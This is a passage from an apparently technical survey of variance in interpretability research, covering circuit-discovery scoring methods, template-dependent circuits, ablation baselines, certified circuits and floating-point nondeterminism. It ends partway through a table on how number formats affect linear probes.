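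### A scoring method with less sampling variance

Part of this variation comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method they call conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If a_k is the activation on an edge at step k and g_k is the gradient there, the two scores for a single number in the activation are

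EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(K−1))/K

CEAP: g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1))

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. In an invented example with two steps, the activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The activation raises the output by 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1 and gives 1.0.

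Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives the higher absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. Integrated gradients can get the order wrong. A transformer is more complicated than a sum of separate branches, so they treat the theorem as a minimum requirement for a scoring method.

To test the effect on stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from roughly 10,000 for each task and compared the circuits from all six pairs of samples. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models, on the same three kinds of task as Méloux and colleagues. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful. The spread over six pairs is only a rough guide to the uncertainty, because the pairs come from four samples. Still, the result shows that some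 sampling variance comes from the measuring method and that a better formula can reduce it without more prompts.

### When different wordings use different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran their stability test separately for each template because they had found that the choice of template changes the circuit. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, spread over many templates, found a separate circuit for every prompt, and compared all the circuits with one another.

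The clearest split appeared in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The templates included frames such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]", where the verb must agree with the first noun, and "The [nouns] that the [noun]", where it must agree with the second. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the other two tasks and in the smaller Pythia model.

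This does not contradict the mean Jaccard index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, and all their prompts for it had the form "The [noun]", so they could not have seen the split. For the other tasks, they pooled the prompts in each dataset and found one circuit for the pool, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

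An invented example shows how pooled circuits can agree when the circuits for individual prompts do not. Half the prompts for a task mention the recipient's name first and half mention it second. Three heads have these effects:

| Head | Recipient first | Recipient second | Average, equal halves | Average, 80% recipient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
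| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the researcher keeps heads with an average effect above 0.3, a dataset split equally between the two prompt wordings gives a circuit of A and B. About 99 of 100 random samples of 100 prompts would return the same two heads, so the Jaccard index between samples would be close to 1. Yet no prompt uses both heads, and the circuit leaves out C, the only head that helps on every prompt. Applying the same rule to single prompts gives A for one half and B for the other, with a Jaccard index of 0 between the halves. A dataset in which 80% of the prompts mention the recipient first gives a circuit of A alone.

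Stability under resampling therefore depends on every sample having nearly the same mix of wordings. A stable result may still change on a dataset with a different mix, or with a wording that the first dataset lacked. This is another reason, besides the design effect, to use more templates, and a reason to report results for each template.

The informal research note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for indirect object identification when its effect was averaged over all the prompts. The feature's activations showed that it was involved only in prompts where the repeated name comes first, such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The note describes a similar problem with a steering vector. The average effect rose smoothly with the vector's strength, but a substantial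 fraction of the individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

The simplest precaution is to report the variance across prompts beside the mean and to plot the individual effects. If researchers suspect a particular factor, such as the order of the names, they can calculate how much of the variance it explains. In the discussion below the note, its author warns that testing many factors until one fits would resemble p-hacking, which is repeating analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers can avoid this by naming the subgroups in advance or by checking a newly found split on fresh prompts.

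### One circuit per task, per template or per prompt

Researchers disagree about what to do when the circuit changes with the prompt's wording. In *Finding highly interpretable prompt-specific circuits in language models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used a different circuit-finding method and also observed that circuits depend on templates. According to Wu and colleagues, Franco's group proposes looking for a circuit for each template instead of one for each task.

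Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because no study can include every way of wording the task. Without a complete circuit, an intervention on the known one could have unexpected effects on new wordings. In one of their tests, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when they patched it on another.

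There are two reasons to doubt the problem is so general. First, the split into almost disjoint groups is the most extreme pattern described in detail, and it comes from a small model and a task whose templates differ considerably in grammar. Second, the number of possible templates matters less than the number of distinct circuits. If a model uses only two circuits across a thousand templates, a random sample of 50 will probably reveal both, unless one is rare.

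One possible remedy is to train models so that different wordings share a circuit. Wu and colleagues examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount on one of the tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for separate algorithms.

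Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A researcher could then test which wordings belong together instead of relying on human judgement. But "this task has one circuit" would be true by definition. The empirical finding would be which ordinary prompts fall inside the task, so a paper that adopts this definition has to report them.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

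Variation in faithfulness needs the same care as variation in structure. Wu and colleagues define a model's behaviour on a prompt as the change in the output measure from the counterfactual input to the clean one. If Q_model is that change in the full model and Q_circuit is the change when only the circuit responds to the clean input, then

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|

An unfaithfulness score of 0 is perfect. If Q_model is 0.80 on one prompt and Q_circuit is 0.72, the unfaithfulness is 0.1. If Q_model is 0.01 on another prompt and Q_circuit is 0.09, the unfaithfulness is 8. Q_circuit differs from Q_model by 0.08 in both cases, and the second score is 80 times as large only because its denominator, Q_model, is close to zero.

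For one verb prompt in GPT-2 small, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness score of 0.267, but some larger circuits scored as high as around 80. The score divides the gap between circuit and model by Q_model. Across prompts, Wu and colleagues found that the extreme scores came mostly from small values of Q_model, while the gap itself tended to be larger when Q_model was large. They conclude that most of this variation is harmless.

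That conclusion holds for the absolute gap but not entirely for the relative one. The same study found that when Q_model is small, the scores are spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of the total. The circuit is therefore less complete on such prompts, although the missing part has little effect on the output.

The score also depends on the choice of average. For the two invented prompts, the mean unfaithfulness is 4.05, which makes the circuit look useless. Summing the changes before dividing gives 0.81/0.81 = 1, a perfect score, because the circuit's shortfall on one prompt cancels its overshoot on the other. The mean absolute gap is 0.08, which describes both prompts accurately. A paper can report that gap in the units of the output measure, along with the size of the model's own effect.

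### Stability depends on the level of detail

A circuit can be stable at the level of large components but unstable at the level of individual neurons. Li and Subramani compared the two levels in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included addition, logic, indirect object identification and school science questions.

Li and Subramani built a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task from the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score. The task circuit consists of the components found in at least half of these prompt circuits. They define reuse as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with the neurons inside the MLP blocks.

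| Components | Number in each model | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 to 1,188 | 88.6% |
| MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 3.9% |

In the smallest model, a neuron-level circuit for one prompt contains about 23,000 neurons. At the median rate of reuse, only about 900 of them would belong to the task circuit. A second scoring method, relevance patching, gave a similar contrast of 78.4% and 4.5%.

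One explanation is that a block can be important on every prompt while the neurons that matter inside it change. If "Mary" activates one set of neurons and "Anna" another, the same block will recur with different neurons. A small set of neurons did recur, and ablating it usually reduced accuracy much more than ablating a random set of the same size. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than circuits made of neurons.

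The figure of 88.6% is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% contains 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the task circuits. If nearly all 23 components are MLP blocks, most of the 26 blocks will appear in more than half of the circuits even if they are chosen at random. High reuse would then show only that MLP blocks rank above attention heads.

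Stricter thresholds are more informative. Mean reuse for heads and blocks fell to 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of the individual circuits, and to 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. For neurons, reuse was below 2% at a 75% threshold and almost zero at 85%. A paper that calls a circuit consistent should therefore state the components, the circuit size and the threshold.

The stable description may also be uninformative about the task. Task circuits made of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between different tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 29.4 points for circuits made of neurons. A claim such as "these blocks matter for addition" may replicate easily because the same blocks matter for almost every task. Detecting this requires comparing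 the circuit with circuits for unrelated tasks, because resampling addition prompts would not reveal it.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Resampling tests only the datasets the researcher draws. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee that covers every small change to a dataset. They randomly delete each prompt with a set probability, run any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the certified circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, such as 95%, and stays out if the share that exclude it exceeds τ. Otherwise the method abstains.

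The guarantee concerns edits, where one edit means adding, removing or replacing a prompt. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, each certified decision stays the same for every dataset within r edits of the original. The radius is

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log(p_del), rounded down

where p_del is the probability of deleting a prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the formula gives 5.67, so r = 5.

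If someone adds five prompts, random deletion removes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The remaining prompts are then a random subset of the original dataset, so the added prompts can influence only the other 41% of runs. Replacing prompts can lower a component's share of the runs slightly more than adding them can, but by no more than 41 percentage points. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs therefore still appears in more than 54%, a majority.

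A larger radius leaves fewer prompts for each run. With a dataset of 1,000 prompts and p_del = 0.9, each run has about 100 prompts and the guarantee covers changes to 5 of the 1,000. Raising p_del to 0.99 increases r to 59 but leaves each run only about ten prompts.

Drawing a new dataset can change all 1,000 prompts, which is far outside either radius, so the certificate does not replace a test on new samples. It also does not cover a template change that affects more than a few prompts, and it applies only to one model and one circuit-finding method with fixed settings. A method that returned the same MLP blocks for every dataset would be certified on all of them, so certification does not show that a circuit is faithful or specific to its task.

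Anani and colleagues tested those qualities separately. In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or higher accuracy. In image-recognition models, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. These results suggest that unstable components are often unnecessary. But the results are experimental and specific to the models and datasets tested, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover them.

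## Ablation baselines and other choices of method

A circuit that appears in every new sample of prompts may still change when the researcher switches components off in a different way. The choice of ablation baseline affects both the size of the measured effect and its meaning.

### Five replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual baselines and proposes a new one. In the table, A(x) is the component's normal activation on prompt x.

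| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers | Harm it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model lose if the component adds nothing? | Later layers may never have received a zero from this component |
| Mean | The average of A over the task's prompts | What does it lose if the output stops varying with the prompt? | The average may be a value the component never produces |
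| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random | What does it lose if the output comes from an unrelated prompt? | The output may point to a name from the wrong sentence |
| Counterfactual | A on a matched, altered version of x | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? | The output may favour the altered prompt's answer |
| Optimal | The constant a* that gives the smallest average loss | How well can the rest of the model do without information from this component? | Even the best constant may mislead later layers slightly |

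Some methods combine these. Wang and colleagues use a counterfactual mean as their baseline, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. Counterfactual ablation also has many versions, because the researcher has to decide what to alter. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the altered prompt contains a randomly chosen name, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one. This is a different task from producing the right name. Some behaviours may have no well-matched altered prompt.

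No formula gives the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Replacing an activation can harm the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need, while spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a head normally passes on the name "Mary". If its replacement comes from a sentence about Anna, the model loses "Mary" and receives "Anna". Later layers may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

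Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion alone. Their loss is the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. They call a method a total ablation if the replacement is independent of the prompt, as it is in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Among total ablations, the optimal constant provably gives the smallest average loss.

Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's prompts when the replacement is always a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt cannot have a lower average loss than a*. Each value it takes is paired with the same distribution of prompts, so its average loss is the average of g(a) over those values, which is at least g(a*). If three equally likely replacements have average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, drawing among them at random gives 0.5, while always using the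 best one gives 0.2.

All total ablations remove all the information the component carries about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal level to spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt and may still carry useful information, such as the sentence's grammar.

The theorem assumes that the researcher wants to know the best performance possible without the component, so it does not justify optimal ablation for every claim. Gradient descent may also miss the true minimum, and a constant fitted to a few prompts may do worse on others. In an unbalanced dataset, the constant can supply the most common answer. If 90% of the prompts need a plural verb, a constant that always favours plurals will keep the average loss low, even if the component distinguished singular from plural.

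### A component that always outputs about 5

Suppose a component outputs 5.1 on half the prompts and 4.9 on the other half. The rest of the model multiplies this output by 0.8 and subtracts 1 to get the logit difference, which is 3.08 on the first half and 2.92 on the second.

| Replacement | Logit difference after ablation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.00 | 16.0 |
| Mean, which is 5 | 3.00 | 0.0064 |
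| Resample | 3.08 or 2.92 | 0.0128 |
| Optimal, for squared error | 3.00 | 0.0064 |

The component's activation is the sum of a constant (5) and a deviation (±0.1). Zero ablation removes both, and the model then ranks the wrong name above the right one, so the component looks vital. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and the component looks unimportant. Both results are correct, because the model depends on receiving a value near 5, but that value carries almost no information about the prompt.

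Real models show the same pattern. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much accuracy on grammar tests falls when the most relevant 1% of units are set to zero and when they are set to their mean. In five of the seven models, average activations were close to zero, and the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. A researcher can therefore check a component's mean before choosing a baseline.

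Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a case in which the baseline determines what belongs in the circuit. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had searched with resample ablation but scored the results against the circuit for zero ablation, and their three search algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the two baselines and searched over edges, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

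### The comparison on indirect object identification

Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison because they thought it was probably the best earlier measure of deletion.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss, median component |
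|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, the optimal-ablation loss is about 11% of the zero-ablation loss. Li and Janson attribute the other 89% to spoofing. Judged by rank correlation, mean and resample ablation order the components almost equally well, although resampling produces larger losses.

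The percentages follow partly from the theorem, which guarantees that no total ablation has a smaller loss than the optimal one. The experiment measures the size of the gap. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods agree, which is evidence of accuracy only if counterfactual ablation is accurate. All these figures come from one small model and one task.

A later test by Mueller and colleagues gave a less favourable result. They scored edges by attribution patching with three baselines, built circuits of many sizes from the scores, and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. Zero is a perfect score on this measure, and random circuits scored 0.72 to 0.75 on these tasks.

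| Model and task | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual ablation had an advantage because Mueller and colleagues also used it to evaluate every circuit, so they expected it to perform best. Their version of optimal ablation was simpler than the original, which learns the constants and the circuit together.

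They also ran a comparison that did not depend on ablating the finished circuit. They trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well the edge scores separated its edges from the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal 0.77 and counterfactual 0.73. The differences are small and come from one model, but counterfactual ablation lacks the large advantage it had in the other test. Neither test shows which baseline is best in general.

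### How earlier findings changed with the method

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the numerical encoding of key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, results with noise had shown a peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, which suggested that the model recalls facts mainly there. With word replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

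Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model in a state it never met in training. On ordinary prompts for indirect object identification, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, the heads gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered a logit difference of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. They called this evidence tentative and did not dismiss results from noise as illusory.

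The output measure also affected which heads were detected. One head in GPT-2 small reduces the model's preference for the right answer, so patching it should lower that answer's probability. After word replacement the probability was already about 0.03 and could barely fall, so the head's effect did not reach the detection threshold. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed the head. Detection also depended on which words were corrupted. Changing the second "John" failed to reveal most of the name mover heads, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

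Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, edges or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of ablation choices. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it with other combinations and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Scores were higher when they ablated edges rather than whole heads, and lower when they ablated at every token position rather than only at the positions outside the circuit.

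Some of these choices follow from the researcher's claim about the circuit. A circuit that consists of edges calls for edge ablation. The replacement value depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model outputs.

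The direction of the intervention can matter as much as the baseline. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name alone. Ablating one in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the whole answer. If the model instead needs both heads, ablating one destroys the answer and restoring one recovers nothing.

### Sweeping the settings of one method

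Méloux and colleagues held the data constant and varied the settings of their circuit search. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, a representative member of the set. On the years task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one change of settings reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so they shared only three.

That change altered both the replacement value and the rule for combining scores. Other results separate the two. The published figures include six direct comparisons of circuits that differ only in whether the baseline was a mean or a counterfactual. The overlap ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, and three of the six pairs were identical. Changing only the scoring formula used to approximate an effect often made a larger difference in this study than switching between these two baselines. In the 15 cases that allow a direct comparison, the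 median overlap was 0.40 and the lowest was zero.

Low overlap can also reflect a difference in size. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, one formula gave a circuit of 448 edges, which had a Jaccard index of 0.016 with the seven-edge median circuit. This equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all seven edges. Along with the Jaccard index, a study should report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains.

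Circuits with different edges often performed about equally well. On the years task, six of the seven settings gave an error of 0.19 or 0.20, and the seventh gave 0.41. On indirect object identification in the same model, five circuits with little overlap also had the same error, but this is less reassuring because the error was high, at 0.69.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of random noise in GPT-2 small, over nine levels from 0.01 to 5. The relative spread in overlap between circuits peaked near 0.2, where the circuits were least consistent. They conclude that the components a search identifies depend on the strength of the intervention. Comparing circuits from weak noise directly with circuits from strong noise would test more clearly whether the mechanism itself appears to change.

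### Two attribution methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani found a similar disagreement between EAP-IG and relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. For the same task, circuits from the two methods overlapped on average by 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and by 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for heads and blocks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

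The circuits also differed in importance. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy more than ablating a matched random set did, and the difference was 56% of the original accuracy. For relevance patching, it was 11%. Both methods are meant to approximate the effect of patching, but Li and Subramani applied them in different directions. They used relevance patching to estimate the effect of restoring clean activations to a corrupted run. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods measured different quantities.

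Their main conclusions nonetheless held when they replaced zero ablation with mean ablation. For heads and blocks, accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97. The extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits, rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points for EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks, and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons, so the contrast between the two levels of detail remained. This check reused the same circuits, so it shows that the effects of ablating them are robust to the choice of baseline, but it doesn't test whether a search with another baseline would find them again.

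### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

Findings from ablating a few components often hold when the baseline changes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.9 over four subsamples of the data. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, whether the baseline was zeros, means or activations from matched prompts.

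Tests that keep a small circuit and ablate everything else are more sensitive to the choice of baseline. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits with counterfactual ablation. When it switched to mean ablation on a task about completing Python documentation, the accuracy of two circuits was 0.00, while a circuit in another model still scored 0.92. The pattern in that work is consistent with sensitivity growing as the experiment ablates more edges, which is plausible because each unsuitable replacement can add misleading information.

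*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a related problem when it repeated its mean-ablation tests with zero ablation. A Llama model kept much of its accuracy when the heads outside one set were zeroed, yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the main circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, so the high accuracy did not show that the heads in the set were essential.

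A finding can also hold across ablation baselines because it would hold for almost any task. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts whether activations were swapped, set to zero or replaced with a mean, but Zhang and Nanda note that this block strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

### Why a baseline does not belong in an error bar

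Suppose a researcher measures one head's effect under three baselines, with these invented results:

| Baseline | Fall in logit difference, 95% interval | Rank among the 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 |
| Zero | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 4 |

The three numbers measure different things, so each needs its own interval for the variation between prompts. Averaging them gives 1.57, with a standard error of 0.52, but this treats the baselines as random draws from a population whose average is of interest, and no such population exists. Adding a second version of zero ablation would raise the average without adding to what we know about the head. The same reasoning applies to output measures and directions of intervention.

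When two approximations of the same patching effect differ, at least one is wrong. Averaging them is a poor remedy because both may err in the same direction. Computing the exact effect for a sample of components shows which approximation is more accurate.

Resample ablation also has true random error, since another draw of the replacement prompt gives another result. With n independent prompts and k independent replacements for each, the squared standard error of the average effect is

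σ²_prompt/n + σ²_draw/(n × k)

where σ_prompt is the standard deviation of the true effects across prompts and σ_draw is the standard deviation across replacements for one prompt. With n = 100, σ_prompt = 0.5 and σ_draw = 1, one replacement per prompt gives a standard error of 0.112. Ten replacements reduce it to 0.059, but no number of replacements can bring it below 0.05 without more prompts.

Mean ablation has a related problem when the average comes from few prompts. An average over one prompt is a resampled activation, and the average approaches the true mean only as the number of prompts grows. This may explain why Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' circuit rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Researchers should therefore report that number.

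### Choosing and reporting a small grid

The researcher should choose the main baseline to fit the claim, before seeing any results. Counterfactual ablation suits a claim about how the model tells "Mary" from "John", while zero ablation suits one about the effect of deleting a head from the network. The plan should also name the output measure, the scoring formula and the conclusions to test.

The next step is to run a small grid of alternatives that another researcher could reasonably defend. Three baselines, two output measures and two scoring formulas make 12 combinations. If that is too many, changing one setting at a time takes five runs, including the main one, but can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. Every run should use the same prompts, so that differences between settings do not come from sampling.

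Circuit studies benefit from separating the baseline used to find a circuit from the one used to test it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did this in a model of protein sequences. It found circuits using four kinds of counterfactual input, tested each circuit with the other three kinds, and measured how many components the circuits shared. The choice of baseline affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism, which a single test with the same baseline for both steps could not have shown.

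The report should then list the result for every setting and identify the conclusions that hold in all of them. In the invented example, the claim that ablating this head lowers the logit difference holds for all three baselines. The claim that this is the most important head holds for only two, so the paper should name them. The claim that the logit difference falls by 1.2 holds only for counterfactual ablation.

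## Numerical nondeterminism

A researcher can keep the prompts, the baseline and every other setting the same and still get slightly different numbers from the same frozen model. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. These differences rarely matter for a large effect on a fixed prompt, but they can obscure a small effect or change the text that a model generates.

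### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single entry of an activation, and these products can be added in many orders. The routines that process a prompt normally add numbers in a set order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that results usually vary for a reason other than the common explanation, which is that the cores of a GPU, the type of processor that runs most models, work in parallel and add their results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU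 gives results that are identical to the last bit.

The order of addition can change with the batch size, which is the number of prompts the GPU processes together. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the routine splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding. A routine is batch-invariant if the result for one prompt does not depend on the batch size. Most standard routines for matrix multiplication are not batch-invariant.

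On a shared server, other people's requests determine the batch size. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

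Changing the GPU can also change the result. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU with standard routines. None gave identical bits on all three, because software selects different routines for different GPUs. When they used routines with a fixed order of addition, all seven results matched exactly across the three types.

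### Three number formats

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary, with fraction bits that set its precision and exponent bits that set its range.

| Format | Fraction bits | Exponent bits | Step between 1 and 2 | Step between 1,024 and 2,048 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 8 | 0.00000012 | 0.00012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
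| float16 | 10 | 5 | 0.00098 | 1 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 8 | 0.0078 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The 16-bit formats bfloat16 and float16 take half the memory of float32. bfloat16 covers almost the same range as float32 but has much larger gaps between adjacent values. float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but cannot hold very large values. In bfloat16, values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026), so values between 1,024 and 2,048, where e is 10, are 2³ = 8 apart.

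Suppose the two highest logits are 1,061.00 and 1,060.27. The difference of 0.73 makes the first token about twice as probable as the second. Bfloat16 has no values between 1,056 and 1,064, so both logits round to 1,064 and the tokens become equally probable. If the logits were instead 1,060.30 and 1,059.57, they would round to 1,064 and 1,056. The difference would grow from 0.73 to 8, and the first token would appear about 3,000 times as probable as the second.

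Logits of this size occur in Pythia-70M, a small language model. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) reports a median logit of 1,061 and a median difference of 0.73 between the top two logits. Running the model in bfloat16 instead of float32 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so the typical probability fell from about 1.1% to 0.13%.

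The final step, which computes the logits, accounted for 1.7 of the 2.1 points of extra loss, so running only that step in float32 would probably prevent most of it. Pythia-70M is an extreme case, because all its logits share a large offset that doesn't affect the probabilities but makes bfloat16 round the logits more coarsely. In the same study, bfloat16 changed an image classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But rounding can also matter for logits of ordinary size. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so the difference between two logits in that range can only be a multiple of 0.125.

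### How much rounding changes a probe

Developers use probes to monitor models for deception or misuse, and may train a probe with one batch size and format but run it with others. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of this mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and all three formats. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not. Some probes read the activations at the last prompt token, and others at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one format at batch size 4 and tested it on the other combinations of format and batch size.

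On prompts, the probes' accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the overall accuracy, so Khatri also compared the verdicts on each example between pairs of runs.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Diverged text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.076% | – | – | 0.04 points |
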